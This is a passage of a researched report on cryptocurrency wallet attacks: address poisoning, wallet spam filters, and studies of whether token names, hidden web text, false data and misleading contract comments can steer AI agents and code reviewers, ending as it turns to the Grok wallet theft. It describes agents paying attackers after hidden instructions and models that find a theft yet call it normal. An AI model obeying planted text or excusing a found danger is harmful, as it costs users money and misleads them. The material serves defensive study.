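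Attackers use three kinds of transfer to create the false entry. A tiny payment of a genuine token puts the look-alike address in the victim's history as a sender. A zero-value transfer can be more convincing, because it can make the victim appear to have paid the look-alike before. Popular token contracts let anyone record such a transfer, because moving zero tokens doesn't require the victim's permission. The third kind is a transfer of counterfeit tokens that matches the amount of the victim's last payment. According to Tsuchiya and colleagues, developers considered forbidding zero-value transfers by third parties but decided against it because existing programs depend on them.

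A theft in May 2024 shows how fast this can happen. In Dau and colleagues' reconstruction, the victim sent 0.05 ether to the intended address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, a look-alike address sent back zero ether and 0.05 units of a fake token. If the victim's small payment was a test, that precaution gave the attacker the amount to copy. About an hour later, the victim sent the look-alike address 1,155 WBTC (a token that represents bitcoin on Ethereum), worth about 70 million dollars. The thief later returned the money, which is unusual.

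Tsuchiya and colleagues found 270 million poisoning transfers sent between July 2022 and June 2024, aimed at 17 million addresses on two blockchains. Dau and colleagues later used a broader method on Ethereum alone.

| Source | Blockchain and period | Poisoning transfers | Payments to look-alikes | Losses in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Ethereum, July 2022 to June 2024 | 17.4 million | 1,738 | 79.3 million |
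| Tsuchiya and colleagues | BNB Smart Chain, same period | 252.7 million | 4,895 | 4.5 million |
| Dau and colleagues | Ethereum, November 2022 to May 2025 | 56.4 million | 4,209 | 166.3 million |

The first study counted only losses in a few major stablecoins, so it left out the WBTC theft. The second covers ether and 100 tokens, extends almost a year later and counts slightly less similar addresses as look-alikes. It also includes people who paid a look-alike from a wallet that the attacker had never targeted. In one such case, the victim sent 28.99 ether to a look-alike that the attacker had used to target a different wallet that had paid the same recipient. Checking only the paying wallet's history would not have revealed the attack.

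On Ethereum, about one poisoning transfer in 10,000 led to a payment. At roughly $1 per transfer, an attacker would spend about $10,000 for each success, and the average theft was about $45,700. Half of the thefts were below about $2,200, but a few huge losses raised the average, the largest of them $20 million. In that case Tether, which issues USDT, froze the thief's address within an hour, before the thief could move the money. Token issuers can sometimes do this, but nobody can freeze ether.

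Attackers more often targeted addresses with larger balances, more transactions and bigger payments. In 79% of the successful Ethereum attacks, attackers had used several competing look-alike addresses against the same victim. Researchers disagree about how many groups are involved. *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (Guan and Li, 2024) attributes 98% of the phishing addresses to four entities. Tsuchiya and colleagues identified 49 groups, and warn that bots which blindly copy attackers' transactions can make separate groups look like one.

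The volume has grown since those studies ended. Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade lowered transaction fees in December 2025. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* reports that USDT transfers below one cent rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after, while transfers above one cent stayed relatively stable. Etherscan notes that some of these small transfers come from legitimate activity such as token swaps, but thinks a large part are probably address poisoning. One Etherscan user had received more than 89 alert emails after making two payments.

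Typing addresses by hand is not a safe alternative. Tsuchiya and colleagues also found 681 payments, totaling $5.5 million, that had gone to apparently mistyped addresses with no attacker involved. Probably nobody holds the keys to recover the money.

### What spam filters catch and miss

Wallet companies and blockchain explorers such as Etherscan can't remove spam from the ledger, so they hide or label it, using rules that all make some errors. Hiding every zero-value transfer is easy, but it also hides the harmless ones people send to test an address. A list of known token contracts exposes tokens that exactly copy a famous name, but is little help in judging a genuine token that has just launched.

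Matching names is even less reliable. Of 5,838 counterfeit tokens that Tsuchiya and colleagues compared with an earlier study, only 1,922 had the exact symbol USDT or USDC. At least 740 others had a version of one of those symbols containing look-alike characters, such as Cyrillic letters.

Only seven of 6,280 counterfeit contracts on Ethereum had published their source code, but few Ethereum contracts of any kind have, so a filter that relied on missing source code alone would also hide many honest contracts. For NFTs, the security network Forta looks for warning signs such as a false total supply and a very large airdrop, although honest projects run large airdrops too.

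Guan and Li (2025), in *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, tested 53 wallets by poisoning an address of their own. They sent it genuine and deceptive transfers of ether and USDT, then looked at what each wallet displayed. Seventeen wallets showed no transfers at all, mostly because of failed communication with the service that supplied their data. The other 36 all shortened addresses, and every one of them displayed at least some of the deceptive transfers:

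- 6 showed all three kinds.
- 10 showed counterfeit transfers, but not all three kinds.
- 15 hid ordinary counterfeits but showed zero-value transfers or a less convincing form of counterfeit.
- 5 showed only tiny payments.

Some filters also removed too much. The data services behind three wallets (Enkrypt, Klever and Pontem) removed every USDT transfer, including the genuine one, so an owner checking whether that payment had arrived would not have seen it.

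Most of this filtering happens before the data reaches the wallet. Three wallets in the test used Etherscan's data service. Two did not display the counterfeits because they requested only transfers of the genuine USDT contract. The third requested all transfers and displayed the counterfeits. An AI agent's balance tool can depend on the same services and on similar choices by its programmers, none of which are visible to the model.

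Test results also vary with the kind of fake and the date. Phantom, a popular wallet, hid a counterfeit token when Tsuchiya and colleagues tried it in January 2025, but Guan and Li found that it showed a token posing as ether. On 2 January 2025, three of four explorers hid zero-value transfers by default but missed tiny ones. Eleven days later, Etherscan detected all the poisoning transfers in the same experiment. It now also shows a reminder when a user copies an address from a suspicious entry.

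Tsuchiya and colleagues showed that better detection is possible with a system that recognised 97.2% of the known look-alike addresses in a reference set and flagged none of the legitimate ones. More than half of its 164 misses occurred because the victim had made a genuine transfer that resembled poisoning, such as a zero-value test. However, the researchers had the full ledger and time to search it, whereas a wallet has to produce a result while its user waits.

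The last chance to stop the loss is when the owner enters the recipient's address. Guan and Li tried to pay two phishing addresses from each of 53 wallets, one Etherscan had already flagged and one they had just created. Only Bybit, Ctrl and OKX clearly warned about the flagged address. No wallet identified the new one as dangerous, although nine displayed a notice that the recipient was unknown, and four of those also prompted for confirmation. The other 42 wallets gave no warning for either address.

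## Can a token name or NFT description steer an agent?

Thieves use token names and NFT descriptions as bait for people, and the same text could in principle steer an agent that reads it while managing a wallet. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented such a theft. The closest evidence, from hidden text on websites and tests with emails, web pages and business records, suggests that false information may be a bigger problem than planted commands, which newer models often ignore.

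### Four conditions for a loss

Planted text can make an agent lose money only if the text reaches the model, it influences the model's output, the agent has a tool that can act on that output, and no later check stops the action.

Whether the text reaches the model depends mostly on which field holds it and which services deliver it. The ERC-20 standard sets no maximum length for a token's name, but the software between the chain and the model can shorten the name or leave it out. An NFT description has room for several sentences, but a program has to follow the link, download the file and pass the description on. A tool that returns only contract addresses and amounts delivers neither names nor descriptions. Spam filters also act at this stage, but Guan and Li found that their results were uneven in wallets made for people. Hiding a token on the owner's screen doesn't protect an agent that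 gets its data by another route. The user's request also matters, because an agent that only looks up the price of ether has no reason to fetch NFT descriptions.

How much weight a token name or NFT description gets depends mainly on the model, which may mistake a stranger's text for trusted text because both arrive in the same context, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A model can also go wrong while treating the text purely as data, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgement manipulation. An agent that ranks products or reviews a document must read the material to do its job, so a dishonest author can influence the outcome without giving the agent an order. The same is true of an agent that helps a user choose between NFTs.

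An agent's tools depend on its design. A command to send money can work only if the agent can make payments, but false information can work through whatever tool the agent is already using for the user's own request.

The last condition depends on the checks around the agent, such as a spending limit or a person who approves each transaction. Some checks miss failures because they examine only the final state. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models NFT tasks on a simulated blockchain and found 63 failures that such a check would have missed. It also compared ways of checking 254 sequences of steps that grant an approval and later revoke it. A check of only the end result missed 239 of them, although such an approval lets another address move assets until it is revoked.

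An agent can also protect its user by stopping to ask a question, but on the artificial tasks where asking was the correct response, 10 of the 15 models succeeded at most 30% of the time. *NFTBench* measures competence rather than resistance to attack, so these failures happened without an attacker.

Because all four conditions must hold, the overall risk can be far lower than the risk at any one step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted description reaches the model in half of all wallets and sways it in a tenth of those cases. If half of the swayed agents can move money, and the checks fail for a fifth of those, the result is one loss for every 200 wallets:

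0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005

That would still be a high rate for this kind of crime. Address poisoning on Ethereum is profitable even though only about one transfer in 10,000 leads to a payment. The average also doesn't show how losses would be distributed. Wallets that run the same agent software share its weaknesses, so a text that worked against one could work against many others, and a text that failed would probably fail against most of them.

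### How strong is the evidence?

| Planted material | Argued | Shown in a published test | Used in a known theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a token name | Yes | None known | None known |
| Text in an NFT description | Yes | None known, though a test platform exists | None known |
| Hidden commands on a website | Yes | Yes, 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox | Found on live sites, but no confirmed payment by an agent |
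| False data that imitates trusted fields | Yes | Yes, with emails, web pages and software projects | None known |

The argument that token and NFT text can steer an agent rests on reasoning about how agents work. Besides the token metadata that Alqithami lists, *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) identifies contract descriptions and transaction memos as routes for planted instructions. It describes token metadata and the Ethereum Name Service, which gives addresses readable names, as particularly vulnerable. The reasoning is sound, since strangers do write these fields and agents do read them, but it doesn't establish how often the text reaches the model or how current models respond to it.

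A project at Kennesaw State University has come closest to testing NFT metadata directly. *Imperceptible Attacks in LLM-aided NFT Transactions via Blockchain Semantic Poisoning* describes a private blockchain where researchers can manipulate the data around an NFT, without changing the contract's code, and study whether a language model then causes an unauthorised transfer or names the wrong owner. The published abstract gives no success rates. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, introduces CrAIBench, a set of tests that includes NFT tasks. The tests simulate planted instructions by corrupting what a tool returns, so they don't show whether a real token's text would reach the agent.

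People on developer forums have claimed success in private tests with token names. They haven't published their set-ups or results, so nobody can check these claims, and the grades in the table don't take them into account.

In the best-known theft involving an agent, from Grok's wallet in May 2026, the instruction came in a public post on X rather than in a token name or NFT description, according to *Indirect prompt injection*, an account of the attack by the security company Zealynx.

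A theft through token text could also have gone unrecognised. The ledger would show a valid transfer from the victim's wallet but not what the model had read beforehand. An investigator would need the agent's logs to establish the cause, and the victim may not have kept them. The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for, say, a contract flaw, where the code stays on the chain for anyone to examine.

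### Hidden text on websites

Criminals have already published text that tries to make agents send cryptocurrency, though on websites and not in tokens. The security company Zscaler described two such campaigns, public by early July 2026, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports hidden instructions on live websites.

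One site in Zscaler's report posed as software documentation. Its operator tuned it to rank highly in search results so that an agent working on a coding problem might find it. The operator also added text, hidden from human visitors, telling AI agents that they needed a three-dollar developer licence to fix an error. The site offered payment by card or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, and issued a worthless key to anyone who paid in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the same operator to ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

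The operators had also put the false demand in the page's metadata, a machine-readable summary meant for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give structured fields like these more weight than the page's ordinary text. That would matter for tokens, whose names and descriptions also arrive as structured fields. However, Zscaler presents this as a general tendency and did not measure it separately.

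To see whether the text worked, Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox, with no real money at risk. Four of the models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gave every agent a way to pay and no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. In terms of the four conditions, the test assumed that the text would arrive, that a tool was available and that nothing would stop the payment, and it measured only how the models reacted. The result therefore doesn't show how often agents on the open web would pay.

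No agent outside the sandbox is known to have paid. The wallet address on the site had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested there, and Zscaler thinks the operator may have used the address in earlier attacks. Even a payment of the exact amount would not prove that an agent sent it, because human developers who opened the site saw the same payment options.

Some later accounts overstate the evidence. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to the campaigns. It is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, and its summary is AI-generated. Zscaler itself writes of "measurable real-world impact", but the results it cites for this come from its own tests.

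The second site copied DeBank, a popular service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar web address. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat the copy as the official site and recommend it first. This time Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the 26 models which addresses they trusted. None accepted the fake when they were also shown the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other web pages but without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

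This is encouraging for agents that handle tokens, because spotting a counterfeit token is much like spotting a counterfeit website. A model that can compare a suspected fake with the original has a good chance of noticing the difference, but an agent can't make that comparison if its balance tool returns only a familiar name.

Tokens differ from websites in ways that make the results hard to transfer. An attacker has to lure an agent to a website, but can send a token to any wallet. However, a token name is too short for the long, detailed story that a web page can hold.

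### False data that gives no commands

Both of Zscaler's sites gave the model instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, in which an attacker instead writes false data that the model mistakes for data from a trusted source. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address, which the mail service provides, along with the message, which the sender writes. If the model mistakes part of the message for the sender's address, it may believe that a colleague wrote the email. The agent then continues the user's task using the attacker's false data.

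The researchers first tested the models alone, using 157 cases from seven kinds of material, including emails, calendar entries, shared files and web pages. Each model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote a comment or how many events a calendar contained, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false answer. The six models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

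| Format | Correct answers without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON, a format that many tools use for replies) | 81.2% to 84.8% | 31.3% to 43.3% |
| Simplified web pages | 97.8% to 100% | 33.3% to 100% |

Reading accurately did not protect a model from attack. GPT-5.2 answered 97.8% of the ordinary web page questions correctly, but every attack on it in that format succeeded. All six models date from 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

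The team then tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in a simulated office with email, banking, file storage and travel booking. The 108 attacks that used false data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the 935 that used planted commands. OpenAI had trained this model to resist commands in outside material, and the training evidently worked, but it did very little against attacks that contained no command.

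Filters that look for commands fail for the same reason. They search incoming text for instructions to the model, but a false record contains only the kinds of values the agent expects, such as names and dates. Llama Prompt Guard 2, one such filter, detected 326 of the 935 planted commands and none of the 108 false-data attacks. A second safeguard compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the agent was doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the correct reason in only one case, so the reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

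| Safeguard added to the agent | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter for planted commands | 50.0% |
| Comparison of actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model, with no tools, to read outside data | 25.0% |
| Rules on which tools and values the agent may use | 22.2% |
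| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% |

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% without a safeguard to 36.5%.

The researchers also confirmed the weakness in real products. A planted product review could make three browsing agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click a button of the attacker's choice, such as one that buys something, when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first, but its message did not identify the button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it labelled the buttons with codes an attacker could not predict. Three coding agents ran an attacker's command that they mistook for a recommendation from one of a software project's maintainers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

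None of these tests used blockchain data. But an indexer's reply has the feature that the attacks exploited, because it combines values from a trustworthy source with text that a stranger wrote. Whether a model would confuse the two in a real wallet depends on the reply's format and what the tool leaves out, and no published result covers that case.

False data can steer an agent without imitating a trusted field. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests false claims that people make under their own names. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The marketplace's records allow a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund either way, so the attack changes only the amount.

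The researchers, who work at Amazon, count text as an attack, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no right to make. This definition suits tokens well because a token's creator may choose its name but has no say in which contract a user meant when asking for a well-known token.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 such cases, varying the text while keeping the harmful outcome the same. Some versions stated what the attacker wanted the agent to do, some misstated a current fact, and others gave a false explanation of a figure the agent could see. Across five models, text that stated the attacker's goal succeeded 15.0% of the time, and false facts succeeded 18.6% of the time. The gap widened when the researchers added a safeguard that detects and removes suspicious text. Stated goals then succeeded only 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for false explanations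 and 12.1% for false facts.

These rates are well below the 49.1% that Choi and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different tasks. In the Amazon cases, the user's request always told the agent which source should settle the question, and agents that resisted nearly always cited that source. Someone who asks an agent to buy a token by name usually gives no such guidance, so the lower rates may understate the risk for a wallet.

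Restricting which tools the agent could use, and how, only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% without any safeguard to 15.4%. The agents were using tools that their tasks required, but with the wrong values. Similarly, a wallet rule that allows purchases would allow the purchase of a counterfeit unless the rule also specified the contract.

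## Can text inside a contract mislead an AI reviewer?

Before a wallet agent sends money to a contract or lets it withdraw tokens, the agent or another model can check the contract's code. The code's author may be a thief and, like the creator of an NFT, can add text for whoever reads it. Tests published in 2026 indicate that such text can mislead a model, mainly when the model has only the compiled bytecode. Models with the source code mostly resisted misleading comments, though less reliably in very large files or when attackers adapted the comments to the reviewer.

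### What a reviewer can read

A comment in a contract's source code can claim anything about the contract, because comments never run. Adding one changes only the fingerprint at the end of the bytecode, according to Sourcify's *exact match vs match*. But source code also shows the contract's logic in a readable form, so a reviewer can check the claim against it.

Bytecode has no comments and few names. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested models on contracts of up to 16.7 kilobytes, or more than 33,000 hexadecimal digits. To learn what such a contract does, a reviewer has to decode the instructions and trace how they move money. Text embedded by the contract's author, such as an error message, converts directly into words and may be the only part a model can read without that work. Since few Ethereum contracts have published source code, an agent examining an unfamiliar one will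 often have only bytecode.

### A test with 13 contracts

Schefold works for the state criminal police of Baden-Württemberg in Germany. In the study's scenario, an investigator finds a suspicious contract without published source code and asks a model for a first opinion. A wrong answer could lead the investigator to pursue an outside hacker when the contract's own author took the money.

Schefold built 13 contracts for the test and kept them off public blockchains. Eleven let a privileged party take the deposits. Nine of these tried to deceive the reviewer, and two left the theft undisguised for comparison. The other two contracts were harmless. Twenty-two models from seven providers, all available in early 2026, received the raw bytecode and gave a single assessment without tools or follow-up questions. Six prompts, each repeated five times, produced 8,528 usable answers. Two of the tested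 models, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini Flash, did nearly all the grading against the known facts, using rules that Schefold had calibrated on 50 answers labelled by a human expert.

The models found the theft in 41.0% of their answers about the undisguised contracts, but in only 21.0% of those about the deceptive ones. Leaving out models from the graders' companies, DeepSeek and Google, barely changes this gap.

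| Type of contract | Number of contracts | Answers that found the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised theft, with honest descriptive text | 1 | 49.8% |
| Undisguised theft, with that text removed | 1 | 32.1% |
| Misleading text | 2 | 37.7% |
| Embedded instructions to the model | 2 | 29.3% |
| Structural deception | 5 | 11.1% |

The two undisguised contracts contain the same theft, so the difference in the models' results shows how much they relied on text even when it wasn't deceptive. Structural deception, which hides the theft in the arrangement of the code, was much harder to detect than misleading text. Models found the theft in the two hardest contracts of this type in 2.3% and 3.5% of answers. Schefold also ran Slither and Mythril, two widely used programs that search contracts for flaws. Neither found the theft in any of the contracts, because each step looks ordinary by itself.

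Claude Opus found the theft in up to 75.6% of its answers about the deceptive contracts, while most models did so in less than 15%. Only five of the 22 models exceeded 50%, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Reasoning at length before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate from 30.7% to 51.5% but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet. Newer models may do better, since all of these date from early 2026 or before.

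The contracts may also favor some models over others. Schefold wrote them with the help of Claude Opus and revised them based on what that model noticed. As a check, a model from a different company generated two more deceptive contracts. A panel of 20 models found the theft in 44% of answers for one and 37% for the other, both within the range for the original set.

The study used only 13 contracts, and only two of them provide the undisguised baseline. The 20-point gap is statistically clear for these contracts but was not significant in a test that allowed for variation between contracts. One of the nine deceptive contracts turned out to be unable to accept standard tokens, although excluding it widens the gap slightly, to 20.6 points. Nobody has compiled a labelled collection of deceptive contracts from real blockchains, so the study can't show how often an agent would encounter one.

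### Text that instructs and text that reassures

The two contracts with embedded instructions best show the effect of planted commands, because they use the same theft mechanism as the undisguised contract. Models caught the undisguised contract 49.8% of the time and the two with instructions 30.1% and 28.4% of the time. The planted text therefore reduced detections by about two-fifths.

Of the 656 answers that missed the theft, 292 quoted the planted text or identified it as an attempt at manipulation, so many of these failures don't look like simple obedience. Schefold suggests that the text uses up effort the model would otherwise have spent on the code. A user who learned from such an answer that the contract contained a suspicious message would still have had good reason to avoid it, which the detection rate doesn't reflect. Grok 4 refused to analyse a contract in 16 of its 390 runs,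 and 15 of those refusals involved these two contracts. Whether a refusal protects the user depends on what the surrounding software does when it gets no verdict.

Another contract combined structural deception with false documentation, including a fabricated audit. Models found the theft in 49.4% of answers, compared with 3.5% for a similar contract without the documentation, apparently because the text gave them a description to work from. But in 205 of the 326 answers that found the theft, the model described it correctly and then called it normal, which Schefold calls rationalisation. In one case, the model explained how the deposits would leave the contract, cited the fake audit as a sign that the project was legitimate, and rated the risk two out of five.

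The headline figures count these answers as detections because the model found the mechanism. If only answers that gave a proper warning count, the detection rate for this contract falls from 49.4% to about 18%, and the overall gap between undisguised and deceptive contracts widens from 20.0 to 23.9 points. The number of rationalised answers is uncertain, since the main grading model identified only 84 of the 205 and a second, more sensitive model identified the rest. Even the lower number is worrying, because such an answer gives the user reason to believe that someone has examined the danger and dismissed it. Six other models judged a sample of answers without knowing the truth, and found the rationalised ones more convincing than those that had simply missed the theft.

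The models' risk ratings also did little to distinguish this contract from a harmless one with a similar design. Models rated the risk at least three out of five in 69.2% of answers about this contract and 69.3% of answers about the harmless one. An agent that refused every contract with such a rating would therefore have refused both about equally often.

Warnings to the models made almost no difference to detection on average. Adding an instruction to ignore commands embedded in the bytecode lowered detection by 0.1 points with one prompt and raised it by 1.2 points with another. Individual models' detection rates changed by as much as 13 points, with some rising and others falling. Across all six prompts, including one that explained that contracts might be deceptive, detection stayed between 19.4% and 22.6%. A prompt with a detailed checklist nearly stopped the models from rationalising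 the contract with the fake audit, but it led them to invent a theft mechanism in 45 answers about that contract, compared with two to nine under each of the other prompts.

Providing the source code helped far more than any wording of the question. Schefold gave eight models eight contracts, six of which contained a theft, both as bytecode and as source code. Detection rose from 41.7% with bytecode to 97.9% with source code. With source code, all 40 answers about the contract with the fake audit found the theft, although five understated how serious it was, and only one of 40 answers about a harmless contract raised a false alarm. This was a small exploratory test with one prompt, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

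### Misleading comments in ordinary programs

If models can check claims against source code, false comments should have little effect on them. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested this in February 2026 with 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw. The versions of each program differed only in their comments, some of which were meant to stop a reviewer from reporting the flaw. Eight models reviewed the programs in 9,366 trials. Three were open (Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B) and five were commercial (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro).

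The hostile comments had no statistically significant effect on any of the models. The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws in programs without comments and 92% to 94% in programs with hostile ones. The three open models found only 53% to 72% without comments. More elaborate deception, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, worked no better.

These results can't rule out a small effect. With 100 programs per model, even five extra misses and no gains would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance. The hostile comments did cause 28 misses, but other programs became easier to judge, which roughly offset them. The programs were also only 15 to 60 lines long, and the comments stayed the same whatever the model answered.

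Cloudflare (2026) got less uniform results with longer programs. The company runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to help detect abuse. In March 2026, its researchers noticed scripts with comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. They added similar comments to 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and had seven models classify the modified scripts in 18,400 calls. Cloudflare didn't name the models in its report of 29 April.

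Twenty comments reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The same number raised another cheaper model's rate from 65% to 75%, and a thousand comments raised it to 91%, because the repetition looked suspicious. With 20 comments, the three most capable models' rates stayed the same or rose by up to five points. But with a thousand, two of these models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal, which could leave an automated system without a verdict.

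Cloudflare also found that the comments' share of the file mattered more than their number. Average detection was 67.3% without added comments. It fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file and rose to about 98% when they made up more than a quarter.

File size had a larger effect. Without any added comments, the models identified at least 94% of scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 17.6% of those larger than three megabytes. Cloudflare attributes the lower rate to malicious code that either lay outside the text the model could take in or went unnoticed among harmless code.

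File size probably explains part of the apparent effect of a low share of comments. Even many comments make up less than 1% of a very large file, so the low-share group probably contains a disproportionate number of large files, which the models usually misjudged anyway. Among files of similar size, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7.2 and +4.9 points, which is much closer to what Thornton found.

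The two studies lead to opposite advice on whether to remove comments before a model reviews the code. Cloudflare recommends removing them but gives no figures for the effect. When Thornton removed them, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, apparently because weaker models benefit from the explanations. Reviewing each program both with and without comments and keeping the findings from both reviews gave a better overall result (96.1%) than removing the comments (93.2%), but cost twice as much.

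### Comments in smart contracts

Neither Thornton nor Cloudflare tested smart contracts. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, did so in August 2026, although with the opposite aim. They wanted to make it harder for attackers to find flaws in honest contracts. Their agents had tools for examining transactions and for turning bytecode partly back into readable code, and they searched 387 real contracts for flaws that thieves had already exploited. For the 341 contracts that don't forward their calls to another contract, the agents fully identified the flaw this often:

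| Model | Original source code | Comments added | Source code withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.2% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 18.2% | 7.3% |

Added comments had a small and inconsistent effect, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better with them. Each model examined each contract only once, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. Withholding the source code cut every model's success rate by about half or more, even though the agents had tools for reading bytecode. This result supports Schefold's finding about source code and extends it to newer models and real contracts. However, the flaws in these contracts were honest mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than a deliberate trap.

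Truthful comments can greatly affect an AI's review. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman and Sakib, November 2026) reported a test on a bridge, a program for moving assets between blockchains. Rahman and Sakib wrote a secure version for Solana and four versions with one flaw each. Five open models, one of them in two settings, reviewed the code with and without its original comments. The models correctly explained the flaw in 24% of 2,400 answers without comments and in 60% with them.

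Most of the gain came from comments that revealed the answer. For two of the flaws, a comment beside the faulty code described the missing check, and for one of these almost every answer was then correct. In a third version, no comment mentioned the missing check, and correct answers fell slightly, from 30 to 20 out of 600. Llama 3.3 70B explained the flaw correctly in only one of 400 answers when the code had no comments, but in 188 when it had them. It was evidently repeating the comments rather than working out the flaw from the code.

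Rahman and Sakib left misleading comments to future work, so their study doesn't show that a false assurance would mislead the same models. But it does show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has understood a contract. Reporting a flaw is even weaker evidence, because five of the six configurations also reported one in the secure version at least 93% of the time.

Names in a contract can influence a review in the same way as comments. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested 15 models on 176 Solidity examples, arranged in nearly identical pairs, one flawed and one sound. Some of the original names hinted at the flaw. Replacing those names lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed contracts caught and the share of sound ones passed, by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The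 logic hadn't changed, so the models must have relied partly on the names.

### Why the results differ

Schefold attributes the contrast with Thornton to what the model can check. When a flaw is visible a few lines below a comment calling the program safe, the model can detect that the comment is wrong. With bytecode, it must reconstruct the logic before it can test the claim, and many models rely on the readable text instead. The sharp rise in detection with source code fits this explanation, as does the small effect of comments in the study by Huang and colleagues.

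But a model that has the source code can still be misled if it can't follow the code. The bridge study provided source code, and comments made an enormous difference because the models interpreted the code so poorly without them. Weaker models aren't necessarily easier to mislead. Thornton's three weaker models missed many flaws, but hostile comments affected them no more than they affected the stronger ones. The risk probably depends on how easy it is to find evidence against a claim. Such evidence was usually easy to find in Thornton's short programs, but usually not in Cloudflare's largest files.

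Another difference is whether the attacker adapted to the model's answers. Thornton, Cloudflare, and Huang and colleagues all used fixed comments. Adaptive attacks have since succeeded far more often. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reported success in over 90% of cases against four AI systems for finding flaws, though in C and C++ programs rather than smart contracts.

In both Schefold's study and Cloudflare's, models did worst when the harmful code was hard to find, either because of its structure or because of the amount of code around it. Persuasive text was a smaller problem. A filter that removed every suspicious sentence would not make that code easier to find, and in bytecode it could also remove the words that helped some models notice the theft.

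Giving the models results from conventional software helps them find some flaws. When Thornton gave them the results of an automated scan to verify, they found 27 of 57 flaws they had previously missed. Susan and colleagues also saw an improvement when they supplied a report from Slither, but the models tended to copy it. One model agreed with Slither more than four times as often after seeing the report. Supplying such a report is a poor safeguard against a deliberate theft of the kind Schefold built, because Slither would report nothing and the model might take that as a sign that the contract is safe.

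An agent can take the simpler precaution of avoiding contracts without published source code. Sourcify's *verified contracts* gives people the same advice, and prefers an exact match between the source code and the deployed program. Few Ethereum contracts qualify, but financial services on the blockchain commonly publish their code to win users' trust, so the rule would limit an agent less if it sticks to established services. A thief can also publish source code, with any comments they like, but this gives the reviewer the version in which models most often found the theft. The agent can still check what a transaction would do before anyone signs it.

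## What part did a gifted NFT play in the theft from Grok's wallet?

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion tokens from a wallet tied to Grok's account on X without stealing a private key or exploiting a flaw in a smart contract. Grok translated an encoded message that the attacker had posted, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that takes orders from posts on X, treated the translation as an order to pay. Many accounts add that the attacker had first sent the wallet an NFT that unlocked transfers, but the evidence for that step is weaker than for the rest.

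### How a chatbot came to have money

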